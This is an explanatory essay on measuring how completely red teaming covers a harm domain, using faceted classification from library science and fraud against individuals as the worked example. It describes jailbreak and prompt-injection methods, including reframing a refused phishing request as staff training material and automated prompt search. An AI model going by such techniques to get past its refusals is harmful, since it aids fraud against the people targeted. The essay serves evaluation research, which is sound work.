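# Using faceted classification to measure how completely red teaming covers a harm domain

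## What does it mean to say that red teaming has covered a harm domain?

Red teaming is the practice of probing an AI system, by hand or with software, to find harmful behaviour. A harm domain is a bounded area of possible harm, such as fraud against individuals. Testers usually report how many attempts they made and what share succeeded, but they seldom report how much of the domain they covered. To calculate how much they covered, they need to define the full set of possible harms in the domain. Faceted classification, a method from library science that describes a subject by combining values from several independent aspects, is one way to define that set.

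### How red teams work

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" represented the United States. The idea later spread to computer security and then to AI development.

A tester working by hand types a request, reads the reply and adjusts the next request. If a chatbot refuses to write a phishing email, the tester may ask again and present the email as training material for bank staff. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. These ranged from tasks on which crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes to programmes that ran for six or seven months before release.

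Software can do the same work in much greater volume. In one arrangement, a language model writes the prompts, the target model answers, and a third model judges the answers. In another, a search program repeatedly alters a single prompt until the target produces a harmful answer. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 20 relied on human testers alone, 42 used AI to write or judge tests, and 14 used automatic search. The other 28 targeted a particular weakness, such as poor performance in less common languages.

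Red teaming, whether by people or programs, requires some idea of what to look for, which often comes from a harm taxonomy, a structured list of kinds of harm. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sorts hazards into twelve categories for its AILuminate benchmark, a standard test for chat systems that includes over 24,000 prompts per language.

### What a success rate measures

The main figure reported from red teaming is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out the harmful behaviour sought. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this rate depends not just on the model but on which harmful prompts the testers start from, how they combine repeated tries, and who or what judges the replies.

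In one comparison, a jailbreaking method (a technique for getting past a model's refusals) had a success rate of 89 percent and its rival had 31 percent. The testers had drawn 392 responses to every prompt for the first method and judged the most promising one, but drew only one response per prompt for the rival. A prompt that works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

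The choice of prompts can matter as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another study's set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included a request for tips on adult dating apps. They judged only one of its ten prompts on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. They treat a success rate as an estimate of the chance of success for a prompt drawn from some distribution of attack goals, so the true value changes when the distribution does. A team that takes all its prompts from one part of a domain may get a good estimate for that part but not for the whole domain.

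In a hypothetical example, two teams test whether the same model will help with fraud. Team A rewords each of its ideas a hundred times, while Team B tries most of its ideas once.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Distinct ideas tried | 10 | 150 |
| Successful attempts | 400 | 80 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Ideas that worked at least once | 4 | 65 |

The 40 percent figure is the same for both teams, so it doesn't distinguish them. Team A has learned a lot about four weaknesses, which is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a fix still works after rewording. Team B has found many more weaknesses but has less evidence about each idea it tried, since one that failed once might have worked on the tenth attempt.

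Real measurements show a similar split. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares five ways of searching for failures in the model Llama-3-8B and records what share of a grid of behaviours each one filled. It reports that the broadest method filled 63 percent and random prompting 5 percent, yet all five reached the maximum failure score. A peak score is a different statistic from a success rate, but it is just as uninformative about breadth.

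### Coverage of what?

Coverage is the fraction of some whole that the tests reached. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. One described the aim as covering "the whole space of possible queries". Another pointed out that this space contains every combination of text and that nobody will ever get through it all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, nearly all of them gibberish, so any real test set would cover a fraction close to zero. A team therefore has to measure coverage against a smaller whole, and researchers have tried several.

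The simplest way to define coverage is with a list of categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a Coverage Score, the number of threat categories out of six that the attacks activated. This measure is very coarse, because six prompts, one per category, could earn the maximum score, and a single category such as fraud includes everything from a forged invoice to a year-long romance scam. A list also doesn't show which combinations were tested. A team may test scams that target elderly people and scams by telephone, but never a telephone scam that targets an elderly person.

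A grid of combinations deals with part of that problem. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) crossed four attacker aims with six kinds of technique to make 24 cells, then identified which cells well-known benchmarks test. Three major benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together covered at most six cells, or 25 percent. Even with three more benchmarks added, none of the six tested attacks that disrupt a service, though the research literature already describes many ways to carry them out.

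A grid omits every distinction that is not one of its axes. This one has no axis for the victim or the language, so a benchmark could fill all 24 cells with English-language attacks on one type of user. Weighting the cells equally also hides differences in how many attacks each contains. Iyer and colleagues place 125 of the 507 entries in their attack taxonomy in one cell (getting around safety training by disguising the text) and only one in another (disrupting a service by the same means), but each cell counts as one twenty-fourth of the total. A faceted scheme is a grid of this kind, usually with more axes, and has both problems.

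One advantage of using past incidents is that they actually happened. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents involving AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which actions to take and carries them out. Researchers staged 89 of these as demonstrations on released products, and 88 of them involved an attacker. Another 72 caused harm in ordinary use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In these, the agent typically did its assigned task but missed an everyday hazard, such as a test database that the live site also used.

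A red team that measured its coverage against the demonstrations would therefore spend nearly all its effort on attackers, and could report high coverage while missing most of what had gone wrong in practice. Records of real incidents also have gaps, because some incidents go unreported and some harms have not happened yet. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's caution that its voluntary aviation safety reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents.

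The last candidate is a region of meaning space. Software can convert each prompt into a list of numbers, which places it in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together, and then group these points into clusters. *RACC* (2026) defines Semantic Cluster Coverage as the share of predefined clusters that a test suite's prompts fall into. Team A's rewordings would probably fall into only a few clusters, so this measure would show redundancy that can't be seen in a success rate.

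But the clusters come from a calibration set of example prompts, so if a harm is absent from that set, it has no cluster and the clusters can't show that testing missed it. Naming the clusters can also go wrong. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) used GPT-4 to label groups of prompts from existing benchmarks with the categories of a published taxonomy. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer "Other" where no category fitted, but it never did.

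### Scheme coverage and scheme completeness

Each of these denominators is a scheme, a description of the domain that somebody drew up. *Scheme coverage* is the share of a scheme's valid combinations that at least one test has exercised. It does not measure *scheme completeness*, which is the share of the domain's real harms that the scheme can describe.

A hypothetical scheme for fraud against individuals classifies cases by channel (email, telephone or text message) and by who the impostor claims to be (a bank, a tax office, a parcel company or a relative). That gives 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. If a red team tests all twelve, scheme coverage is 100 percent. But suppose a consumer agency has files on 1,000 recent cases, and only 300 fit any of the twelve combinations. The rest include romance scams on dating apps, fake investment sites and bogus landlords. Judged by those files, scheme completeness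 is 30 percent.

Further testing within the twelve combinations can't raise the second number. Enlarging the scheme can, but it lowers the first number, scheme coverage. If the team adds dating apps as a channel and a romantic partner as an impostor, there are 4 × 5 = 20 combinations. The team has tested twelve of them, so scheme coverage drops to 60 percent, even though the team knows as much about the model as before. A team that wants a high coverage figure therefore has a reason to keep its scheme small.

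Coverage measures also differ in whether an attack must succeed to count. *AutoPI* (2026), a system that attacks AI agents by planting instructions in material they read, counts a technique only if it works at least once. Under that rule, measured coverage is lower for a well-defended model, however widely the attacker searched. Scheme coverage, as defined here, counts a test whether or not the attack succeeds.

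MLCommons acknowledges that its AILuminate benchmark is incomplete. The benchmark has prompts in all twelve of its hazard categories, but each test is one prompt and one reply, so it omits hazards that appear only in longer exchanges, such as bias. This restriction is common, and 19 of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed worked on single exchanges.

Broad taxonomies have gaps too. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI and compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts compiled into 24 subdomains. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered eight and missed three, including the centralisation of power. It also contained harms that the MIT list lacks, such as grief after the withdrawal of an AI companion. The comparison shows that neither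 list contains the other, but it cannot establish how complete either one is, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American.

A team that uses the same scheme to write its tests and to score them will not notice any of this. *AutoPI* uses one taxonomy both to guide its attacks and to count them, and because of this circularity its evaluation includes a diversity measure that uses no taxonomy.

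Faster searching doesn't fix incomplete coverage either. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attackers now beat human testers on the standard benchmarks, but adds that teams in a few jurisdictions wrote those benchmarks in English. It uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model covers and the population that receives the system.

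### How the field describes the gap

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues called red teaming "ill-structured". Organisers often gave broad instructions, hoping testers would cover many risks. But some testers, short of time, kept returning to one area where harmful output was easy to produce, and areas that were harder to attack may have gone entirely untested. Still, in all six cases red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

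A year later, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that red teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, but that existing practice suggests its main objective is a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface". They took up the criticism that in-house teams cannot achieve this because their members are too alike or insufficiently blinded, or because they favour the developer's categories of harm over ones that users might articulate.

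They propose public exercises as a remedy. A pilot with the US standards institute NIST enrolled 457 people, and one with Singapore's media regulator spanned nine countries and languages. Recruiting so widely plausibly brings in harms that a company's own staff would not think of, but it does not supply a denominator for measuring coverage. The NIST pilot gave participants three scenarios (harmful meal plans, faulty travel advice and film spoilers), and a third exercise, at a security conference, used six categories from an existing typology.

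The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is more cautious about what red teaming can achieve. It lists the freedom to adapt tests to a specific system as a key advantage over benchmarks, but warns that red teaming "may fail to surface important classes of risks" and that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low. The make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change how much of the risk surface an exercise covers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods and finds that the instructions alone vary along thirteen dimensions.

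Some proposed fixes concern disclosure. Feffer and colleagues wanted red teams to name the significant areas they had knowingly left untested, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmark developers document excluded risks and acknowledge that a pass guarantees nothing about untested ones. Such lists would make a coverage figure much easier to interpret, but they can include only the omissions testers know about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that testing before release deals with failures somebody anticipated, while deployment may produce others.

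## How does facet analysis break a subject into parts?

Facet analysis is the procedure for building a faceted scheme. Such a scheme combines values from separate lists, so it can describe many combinations without anyone having to think of each one. Librarians developed the method in the twentieth century to arrange books and indexes. Online shops use a version of it when they let customers filter cameras by brand, price and resolution.

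### Listing classes and building them

An enumerative scheme lists its classes in advance, so a library using one can give "mathematics in nineteenth-century France" its own class only if the scheme's editors included it.

S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician turned librarian, found that the Dewey Decimal Classification, the best-known scheme of this type, worked poorly for subjects with more than one aspect. *Colon Classification (CC)* (Satija, 2017) gives the example of a book on the anatomy of flowering plants, which a librarian could put under either plant anatomy or the botany of flowering plants. In 1924 Ranganathan watched a salesman in a London department store build different toys from one Meccano kit, a set of metal strips, nuts and bolts. He decided to build classes by combining parts in the same way, and published his Colon Classification in 1933.

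Hjørland's *Facet analysis* explains the method with books on mathematics in different countries and periods. In the first step, analysis, the classifier separates country from period and makes a list for each. In the second step, synthesis, the librarian takes "France" from one list and "nineteenth century" from the other and joins them to "mathematics".

Suppose there are 50 countries and 10 periods. An enumerative scheme needs 50 × 10 = 500 classes to describe every pairing, while a faceted scheme needs 50 + 10 = 60 entries. If the classifier adds a third facet with eight branches of mathematics, the faceted scheme grows to 68 entries and can describe 4,000 combinations. In general, adding the number of values in each facet gives the number of entries, and multiplying them gives the number of combinations.

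A faceted scheme can also cover things that don't exist yet. Douglas Foskett's *The Construction of a Faceted Classification for a Special Subject* describes a scheme for the manufacture of containers. One facet listed materials, including metal and paper, and another listed operations, including drawing, which means stretching a flat sheet into a hollow shape. Manufacturers drew only metal at the time. When they began to draw paperboard a few years later, the scheme could describe it by combining the entries for paper and drawing, with no new entry needed.

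It could do so because Foskett kept a single list of operations for all products. He also considered a separate list for each product, which would have been easier to use because every item would be relevant. But a list for paper containers would probably have left out drawing, since nobody drew paper. A red team faces the same choice between keeping one list of tricks for all channels and listing, for each channel, only the tricks that fraudsters are known to use there.

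### Ranganathan's five categories and Vickery's thirteen

The analyst still has to decide which aspects to separate. In the early editions of the Colon Classification, Ranganathan named the facets differently in each subject. In 1952 he reduced them all to five fundamental categories. Hjørland (2008) defines these plainly in *Facet, facet analysis and the facet-analytic paradigm in knowledge organization (KO)*. The example in the table is a book on the repair of wooden ships in nineteenth-century Norway.

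| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | What distinguishes the subject | Ships |
| Matter | The physical material | Wood |
| Energy | Any action that occurs | Repair |
| Space | The place | Norway |
| Time | The period | Nineteenth century |

According to Satija, facet analysis won wide acceptance, but few people believed there were exactly five categories. Brian Vickery, a member of the Classification Research Group who worked at the chemical company ICI, proposed thirteen: substance or product, organ, constituent, structure, shape, property, object of action, action, operation, process, agent, space and time. He meant the longer list for science and technology, where a category like "energy" is too broad to distinguish a chemical reaction from what a chemist does to observe it.

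In *Subject Analysis for Information Retrieval*, Vickery illustrates the sorting with terms from chemistry. Alcohol is a kind of substance, liquid is a state of it, volatility is a property and combustion is a reaction. Analysis is an operation that a chemist performs on the substance, and a burette is a device for performing it. The classifier asks how each term relates to the subject as a whole and groups the terms that relate to it in the same way.

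A category is therefore broader than a facet. In the second edition of the Bliss Bibliographic Classification, a general library scheme that the Group's work shaped, the category "part" becomes the facet "parts, organs and systems of the body" when applied to medicine. *Bliss Bibliographic Classification second edition (BC2)*, an encyclopedia entry from the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), reports that the editors adjusted their categories to suit the subject, and in 1993 used a new one, "relation", for mathematics. Because the categories can change, it is hard to argue that they are fixed features of the world, and they work better as a checklist of aspects that an analyst might forget.

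Writers do not agree on what "facet" means. Raghavan (2024), in *Facet, Facet Analysis and Facet-Analytic Theory*, finds the word used for a principle of division, the set of classes it produces, and a general category, among other things. Hudon, in *Facet*, traces part of the confusion to Ranganathan, whose categories described both what a thing is and the role its name plays in a subject heading.

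### Six steps, of which a test plan needs two

Jack Mills, who led the revision of the Bliss scheme, regarded faceted classification as "the only viable form" for making information predictable to find. Mills (2004), in *Faceted Classification and Logical Division in Information Retrieval*, draws on the Bliss work for a detailed account of the steps. The scheme's own introduction, which Mills wrote with Vanda Broughton in 1977, sets out six parts, roughly in the order in which the editors made them:

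1. Sort the subject's vocabulary into broad facets.
2. Divide each facet into arrays, which are smaller groups that each follow one specific principle.
3. Choose a citation order, the order in which a compound subject names its facets.
4. Choose a filing order for the resulting classes.
5. Devise a notation, the letters and numbers that keep the classes in that order.
6. Make an alphabetical index.

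The first two steps follow the rules of logical division. Mills called the third and fourth "extralogical" because they depend on what readers will find helpful. A red team needs only the first two steps to count combinations, though an index of terms would help two testers label the same attack the same way.

### The rules of division

The first rule is that each list divides its subject by a single principle. ISKO's entry on the Bliss scheme, for example, divides people by age into infants, children, adolescents and adults, and separately by religion. The second rule is that the values in a list exclude one another, so that nobody is both a child and an adult. A classifier can still combine values from different lists, as in "Hindu children". The third rule is that the values in a list together cover every case, so that everyone has a place in it.

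A list of fraud types such as "telephone scams, romance scams, scams against the elderly" breaks all three rules. The first item is a channel, the second a pretext and the third a kind of victim, so a fraudster who courts an 80-year-old widower by telephone belongs under all three. The list also has no place for a forged invoice emailed to a young shopkeeper. Separate facets for channel, pretext and victim would remove the overlap, but each facet would still need enough values to cover the invoice.

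Experienced classifiers sometimes break the rules for practical reasons. Foskett's scheme for occupational safety and health has one facet that contains both industries, such as coal mining, and special classes of workers, such as the blind. He combined them because most reports concern ordinary workers, and recording "normal" each time would waste space in the index. This was sensible for an index, but a team that used the same lists to count combinations, taking one value from each facet, would have no cell for blind workers in coal mines.

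Satija notes that classes need to be mutually exclusive only on a shelf, where a book can stand in only one place. In an online catalogue, finding the same item under two headings is an advantage. But classes also need to be mutually exclusive when they are used to count coverage. If a channel facet contains both "email" and "online message", a single phishing email may fill two cells, raising the coverage count even though the team has tried nothing new.

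The third rule is the hardest to satisfy. Adding a final value called "other" makes any list formally complete, but it groups unlike things together, so testing one of them would mark the whole value as tested.

None of these rules specifies how finely to divide a subject. Vickery observed that there is "no natural end" to analysis, since any two things differ in endless ways. A classifier can keep "thermometer" as one term or break it into instrument, measurement and temperature. He concluded that the level of detail must depend on the purpose. In a scheme with three facets, splitting every value in two multiplies the number of cells by eight. Two teams that run the same tests but use different levels of detail will therefore report very different coverage.

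### Literary warrant

Classifiers usually choose a facet's values by literary warrant, the rule that a term enters a scheme because the domain's own documents use it. In Vickery's version, the scheme must be able to express any subject that has appeared in the literature and that somebody may want to find. When no combination of existing terms can describe a new subject, the classifier has to add terms.

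Foskett's work on occupational safety shows the rule in use, in what is itself a harm domain. He began with the subjects of published articles, such as the lighting of underground roadways in coal mines, the guarding of machines used by blind workers, and the registration of accidents in nuclear reactors. From these he drew out the recurring aspects:

- special classes of workers
- industries
- sources of hazard, such as dust, radiation and machines
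- accidents and diseases
- means of prevention
- organisation and administration

He called the last of these miscellaneous, and included it only because the literature required it. He filled the lists from standard reference works, and took much of the "sources of hazard" facet from a model safety code issued by the International Labour Office.

Foskett doubted that starting from Ranganathan's five categories would have helped here. Ranganathan ranked his categories from the most concrete to the least, and Foskett asked in what sense frostbite is less concrete than static electricity. He also warned that the lists can probably never be complete, and that trying to find every item wastes time. He thought it more important to leave room for new items.

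Warrant limits a facet's values to those found in documents, but it doesn't limit how values can be combined. Paper and drawing both appeared in Foskett's sources, so his scheme had a place for drawn paperboard before anyone wrote about it. It would have had no place for a material that appeared in no document. A faceted scheme can therefore lead a red team to untried combinations of known elements, but it helps much less with an element that is missing from the records or a harm that fits no existing facet.

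### Why order matters on a shelf and hardly at all in a test plan

A printed book has one position on a shelf, so a library has to decide which facet comes first. The Bliss scheme arranges education by the type of person taught, then the subject, then the teaching method. A book on teaching primary school children to read with phonics is therefore shelved with other books on primary school children. Books on phonics are scattered because each is shelved by the age group it covers.

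Foskett's safety scheme puts the source of a hazard before the means of prevention, so a report on guards for presses is filed with other reports on presses, and a report on guards for winches with other reports on winches. This scatters the reports on guards. Reversing the order would bring them together but scatter the reports on each machine. Every order scatters something, so the classifier chooses the one that suits the most common searches. Foskett admitted that he and his colleagues had mostly picked their orders by instinct and found reasons afterwards.

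Software removes most of this problem. The textbook chapter *Faceted Classification* notes that a digital system can rearrange a whole collection whenever the user puts a different facet first, and Raghavan agrees that rules of order matter less now that machines do the searching. Order doesn't affect coverage in a test plan either, since the plan is a table with one column per facet. "Telephone, bank, elderly victim" is the same cell as "elderly victim, telephone, bank", and the number of cells is the product of the number of values in each facet, which is the same in any order.

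Order can still affect which cells get tested. If a team sorts its plan by channel, works down the list and runs out of time two-thirds of the way through, it may have tested every email and telephone scam but no text-message scams. Shuffling the rows first would spread the untested cells across the channels.

### Hierarchies, trees, paradigms and facets

The information scientist Barbara Kwasnik compared facets with three older structures in *The Role of Classification in Knowledge Representation and Discovery* (1999). In a hierarchy, such as animal, mammal, dog, each class inherits whatever is true of the class above it. A tree also branches, but without inheritance. For example, a finger is part of a hand, but what is true of hands need not be true of fingers.

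A paradigm is a table that crosses two attributes, such as a table of relatives with sex along one side and type of relation along the other. The grid of attacker aims and techniques that Iyer and colleagues used to compare benchmarks is a paradigm. Facets extend the idea to any number of attributes. A cataloguer can describe both a vase and a desk by period, place of origin and material without deciding whether period or place is more fundamental.

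A good hierarchy requires a fairly complete understanding of the domain, because the classifier has to know which distinctions come first. A faceted scheme can start with partial knowledge and add new values later. But it is hard to choose the right facets and to picture the resulting scheme, and the scheme doesn't show how the facets relate to one another. Vickery noted, for example, that the terms "bacteria", "destruction" and "dyestuffs" fit both dyes that kill bacteria and bacteria that break down dyes.

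Kwasnik's most useful point for coverage is that an empty cell in a paradigm should prompt us to ask why it is empty. In a table of English words for relatives, "brother" and "sister" fill two cells and "uncle" and "aunt" fill two more, but the cell for a female cousin is empty because English has no separate word for her, even though female cousins exist. In other tables, a cell is empty because the combination is impossible or because nobody has looked for it. A red team has to separate these cases before it counts anything, because impossible combinations don't belong in the denominator, while untried ones are what it wants to find.

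The best-known success of this kind is the periodic table, whose gaps suggested that there were undiscovered elements and what properties they would have. The gaps were informative because the table's arrangement followed real regularities among the elements. An empty cell in a table with badly chosen axes may mean very little, and Hjørland's main criticism of facet analysis concerns how its users choose the axes.

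### Do facets come from logic or from the world?

Hjørland, a Danish specialist in knowledge organisation, argues that facet analysis relies too much on logical division and too little on evidence. Logical division starts with a class and splits it by a principle chosen beforehand, whereas empirical classification starts with individual cases and groups them by what they share. Logical division can produce classes that are neat but useless. For example, one can divide animals into those under ten grams and those from ten to twenty, but this division has little use. John Stuart Mill made a similar complaint about sorting plants by their number of stamens, because plants with five stamens have little else in common.

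Hjørland's second objection is to treating concepts as fixed building blocks. Ranganathan's Meccano strips stay the same whichever toy they are in, but Hjørland thinks modern theories of meaning make it doubtful that concepts do. He also points out that logic didn't reveal that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists discovered this after centuries in which educated people thought water was an element. If the basic parts of a subject have to be discovered, a librarian who derives them by thinking about words may get them wrong.

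The defence is that facets come from the literature, a principle called literary warrant. Vickery wrote in 1959 that classifiers cannot group the terms of a new field *a priori* and must begin with "a concrete examination of the literature". Foskett worked this way, reading the articles first and deriving the facets from them. Raghavan also calls the approach bottom-up. Hjørland is not satisfied with this argument because Vickery does not explain how to get from the literature to the categories. Mills gave some indirect support by writing that a colleague's inductive method had produced remarkably similar classifications, but Hjørland could find no empirical evidence for that claim.

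Warrant seems to justify the choice of values well and the choice of facets less well. Anyone can check whether fraud reports mention text messages, but it is much harder to check whether "channel" divides fraud better than, say, the emotion the fraudster exploits. Two careful analysts with the same files might choose different facets. Francis Miksa, an American historian of classification, suspected that Ranganathan's facets reflected a need for more order among subjects "than actually exist".

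The objection about meaning also has a partial answer. The Classification Research Group let a concept change category with its context, so that straw is a plant in botany, a by-product in agriculture and a material in building. But a value can still change meaning within one domain. In the small fraud scheme with three channels and four impostors, "a relative" on the telephone has to sound like the victim's son, while "a relative" by text message needs only a plausible story about a new number. The same value therefore describes two different attacks. This is a limited problem if a team tests every combination separately. It is a bigger one if the team tests the relative only by text message and assumes that the telephone version will behave the same way.

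### Vickery's reservations and the Cranfield tests

In 1955 the Classification Research Group issued a manifesto calling for faceted classification as the basis of all information retrieval. Hjørland found that supporters of the method rarely discussed its limits. Vickery was an exception, and published a list of its disadvantages in 1966. He concluded overall that faceted schemes have an intermediate degree of structure. They constrain the user more than an index of ordinary words does, but offer fewer ways to search than more highly structured codes.

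Ranganathan's greatest hope for the method, that it would need little revision, also failed. He came to describe the Colon Classification as nearly self-perpetuating, with its own devices for making new classes. Satija concludes that history has proved no classification can be self-perpetuating.

Researchers at Cranfield in England tested the manifesto's claim. *The Evaluation of Systems Used in Information Retrieval* sets out their plan for three indexers to index 18,000 papers on aeronautics with four systems under strict time controls. The systems were the Universal Decimal Classification (a descendant of Dewey's scheme), an alphabetical list of subject headings, a faceted classification made specially for the subject, and Uniterm, which tags each paper with separate single words.

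Cleverdon (1991), who ran the project, recalls that several hundred people in 58 organisations supplied the questions. Each question came from one paper in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. All four systems succeeded in roughly 74 to 82 percent of searches, with Uniterm slightly ahead and the faceted classification last.

The researchers then ran a supplementary test of the faceted scheme, entering each topic at several places in the file instead of one. Its success rate rose to 83 percent. Vickery took this as support for the claim that improved faceted schemes are no less efficient than other systems, a much more modest claim than the manifesto's. The comparison is uneven because the other systems' figures come from a different test. Still, the gain suggests that much of the trouble came from the fixed citation order, which a test plan does not have. That order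 had made papers hard to find by any facet except the first.

A second round of Cranfield tests was less encouraging for elaborate indexing in general. *Aslib Cranfield research project* reports that the eight index languages built on single terms performed best, the six based on an engineering thesaurus came next, and the fifteen built on concepts performed worst. The tests measured how well people could find documents, and a scheme that is good for retrieval may still omit much of its domain, or the reverse. For red teaming, the results apply most closely to record-keeping. A team that stores channel, impostor and victim as separate labels on each test can search and regroup its results later. This is harder if the team files each test under a single compound code, because each test then has only one place, like a book on a shelf.

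## How would a red team build a facet scheme for one harm domain?

Fraud against individuals is a convenient worked example because police, survey designers and AI companies have described it in detail, so a red team can take its terms from existing documents, as Foskett did for workplace safety. The finished scheme has six facets and 24 values, which combine into 3,840 cells. Every value is a broad category without instructions for carrying out a fraud.

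### Which cases belong

The team first has to decide what counts as fraud against an individual. Beals, DeLiema and Deevy (2015), in *Framework for a Taxonomy of Fraud*, define fraud as knowingly deceiving someone, for money, about promised goods, services or other benefits. They wrote it for a US victim survey, so they had to decide borderline cases. They left out identity theft because the thief usually takes the information without the victim's knowledge, whereas a fraud victim agrees to something. They also tried to exclude poor customer service, though a seller who never ships an item could be a fraudster or disorganised.

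Other researchers draw the boundary of fraud differently. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Beals and colleagues would count only the romance scams as fraud against individuals, since someone impersonating a chief executive usually takes a company's money. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists fraud under both economic and corporate harm and financial harm to people, and puts identity theft under a third heading, reputational harm. If a team took its boundary from one of these works and its test requests from another, some requests would not fit any cell.

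Beals and colleagues count a fraud only if the victim lost money. That suits a survey but not a red team, because nobody loses money in a test. The UK's Fraud Act 2006, which Mai and colleagues used as a framework, is a better model. It requires a dishonest false statement and an intention to gain or cause loss, but the fraud doesn't have to succeed.

For this example, the domain covers any attempt to get money or account details from a person by deceiving them about what they will receive, prevent or support. This includes phishing, which tricks the victim into typing a password. The domain excludes theft of card numbers without deceiving the cardholder, fraud against companies, and honest errors such as a chatbot's bad pension advice.

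The team also has to choose what to classify. Beals and colleagues give each whole event one code. In one of their examples, a woman met a man on a social networking site and posted cheques to him after he claimed to be stuck in Nigeria. But a fraudster who wanted a model's help with such a scam might ask for a dating profile in one request and a plea for money in another. A red team sends requests, so it needs a label for each one.

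### Where the terms come from

Incident reports are the easiest source to search. OpenAI describes a common pattern in the scams it has disrupted: the "ping" (a cold approach), the "zing" (creating enthusiasm or panic) and the "sting" (taking money or information). In one network, OpenAI found fake dating profiles, fictitious investment experts and false police officers, along with forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds targets and channels. One operation often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. Other operations used text messages, fake recruitment messages or social media adverts. These reports contain many terms for pretexts and channels, but they cover only misuse OpenAI detected on its own models.

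Laws and court cases help identify acts that come before any contact with a victim. The Fraud Act, for example, covers making or supplying articles for use in fraud, which is a good reason to include preparation as a stage. Court records omit offenders who were never caught. A developer's usage policy shows what the developer has committed to forbidding, but it may cover the whole domain with one word, such as "scams".

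Beals and colleagues tested their draft fraud taxonomy on 300 complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, found gaps, and added types of fraud. They also decided that their planned survey should not always use the taxonomy's terms, because many people who lost money in a "commodity pool fraud" would not report it under that name or even think of themselves as victims. They planned to ask how the offer reached people, what they expected but did not receive, and how much they lost. The answers to the first two questions fit directly into facets for channel and pretext, but victims are much less likely to know whether the offender worked alone.

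Insiders know how scams are run, and some will talk to researchers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting, in which a false romance usually leads to a fake investment. It describes how scam compounds divide up their staff. But because so few victims were interviewed, a scheme that took all its terms from these interviews would mostly describe the work of running a scam and include little about what victims experience.

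Mai and colleagues combined several of these sources. They took stages from the law and from analyses of incidents, chose scenarios using an incident database, and asked police and policy officials to check the result. A team that does the same should record which documents use each term, so that others can check the term's literary warrant.

### From a pile of terms to six facets

The collected terms mix several principles of division. Beals and colleagues observed that people name frauds after the means of communication (mail fraud), the product (lottery fraud), the strategy (advance-fee fraud), the victims (elder fraud) or the offender (employee fraud). Each of these principles is a possible facet.

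Their own taxonomy is partly faceted. It sorts frauds into a hierarchy by what the victim expected to get, then adds separate tags such as contact method and age. An emailed prize scam is classed as a prize fraud and tagged as email, so nobody has to choose between prize fraud and internet fraud. *ScamWorld* (2026), a benchmark that exposes AI web agents to reconstructed scam websites, also labels each site's scenario, fraud mechanisms and final action separately.

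The team then checks each draft facet against the rules of division. Lists that worked well for their original purpose often fail.

**Offender.** Mai and colleagues used three types: non-technical individuals, technical individuals, and organised technical groups. These types mix technical skill with the number of offenders and leave no place for a group with little technical skill. Such groups may be common, since *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites a UN estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams. The example scheme divides offenders only by how they are organised.

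The target facet uses age bands because each cell needs exactly one value for the target. The victim tags in Beals and colleagues' taxonomy can overlap, which is fine for tags but doesn't work for cells. They include people over 65, veterans, people with cognitive impairments and repeat victims, so a 70-year-old veteran who has lost money before would get three of them.

**Pretext.** Beals and colleagues sort frauds into seven types by expected benefit, and the types pass the test fairly well. The example merges them into four to limit the number of cells. Investment, employment and prize frauds are combined because they all promise money, and charity and relationship frauds because they both ask the victim to support somebody.

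**Channel.** The same taxonomy groups email with the internet but gives text and direct messages their own value, so a direct message on a website could go under either. The example puts all private written messages under one value.

**Stage.** Mai and colleagues list planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling as stages. But falsification (such as inventing an identity) and scaling can happen at any time. They are kinds of work, so they belong in the facet for the help requested. Engagement is too broad. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) separates public lures, private trust-building and the final transfer, much like OpenAI's ping, zing and sting.

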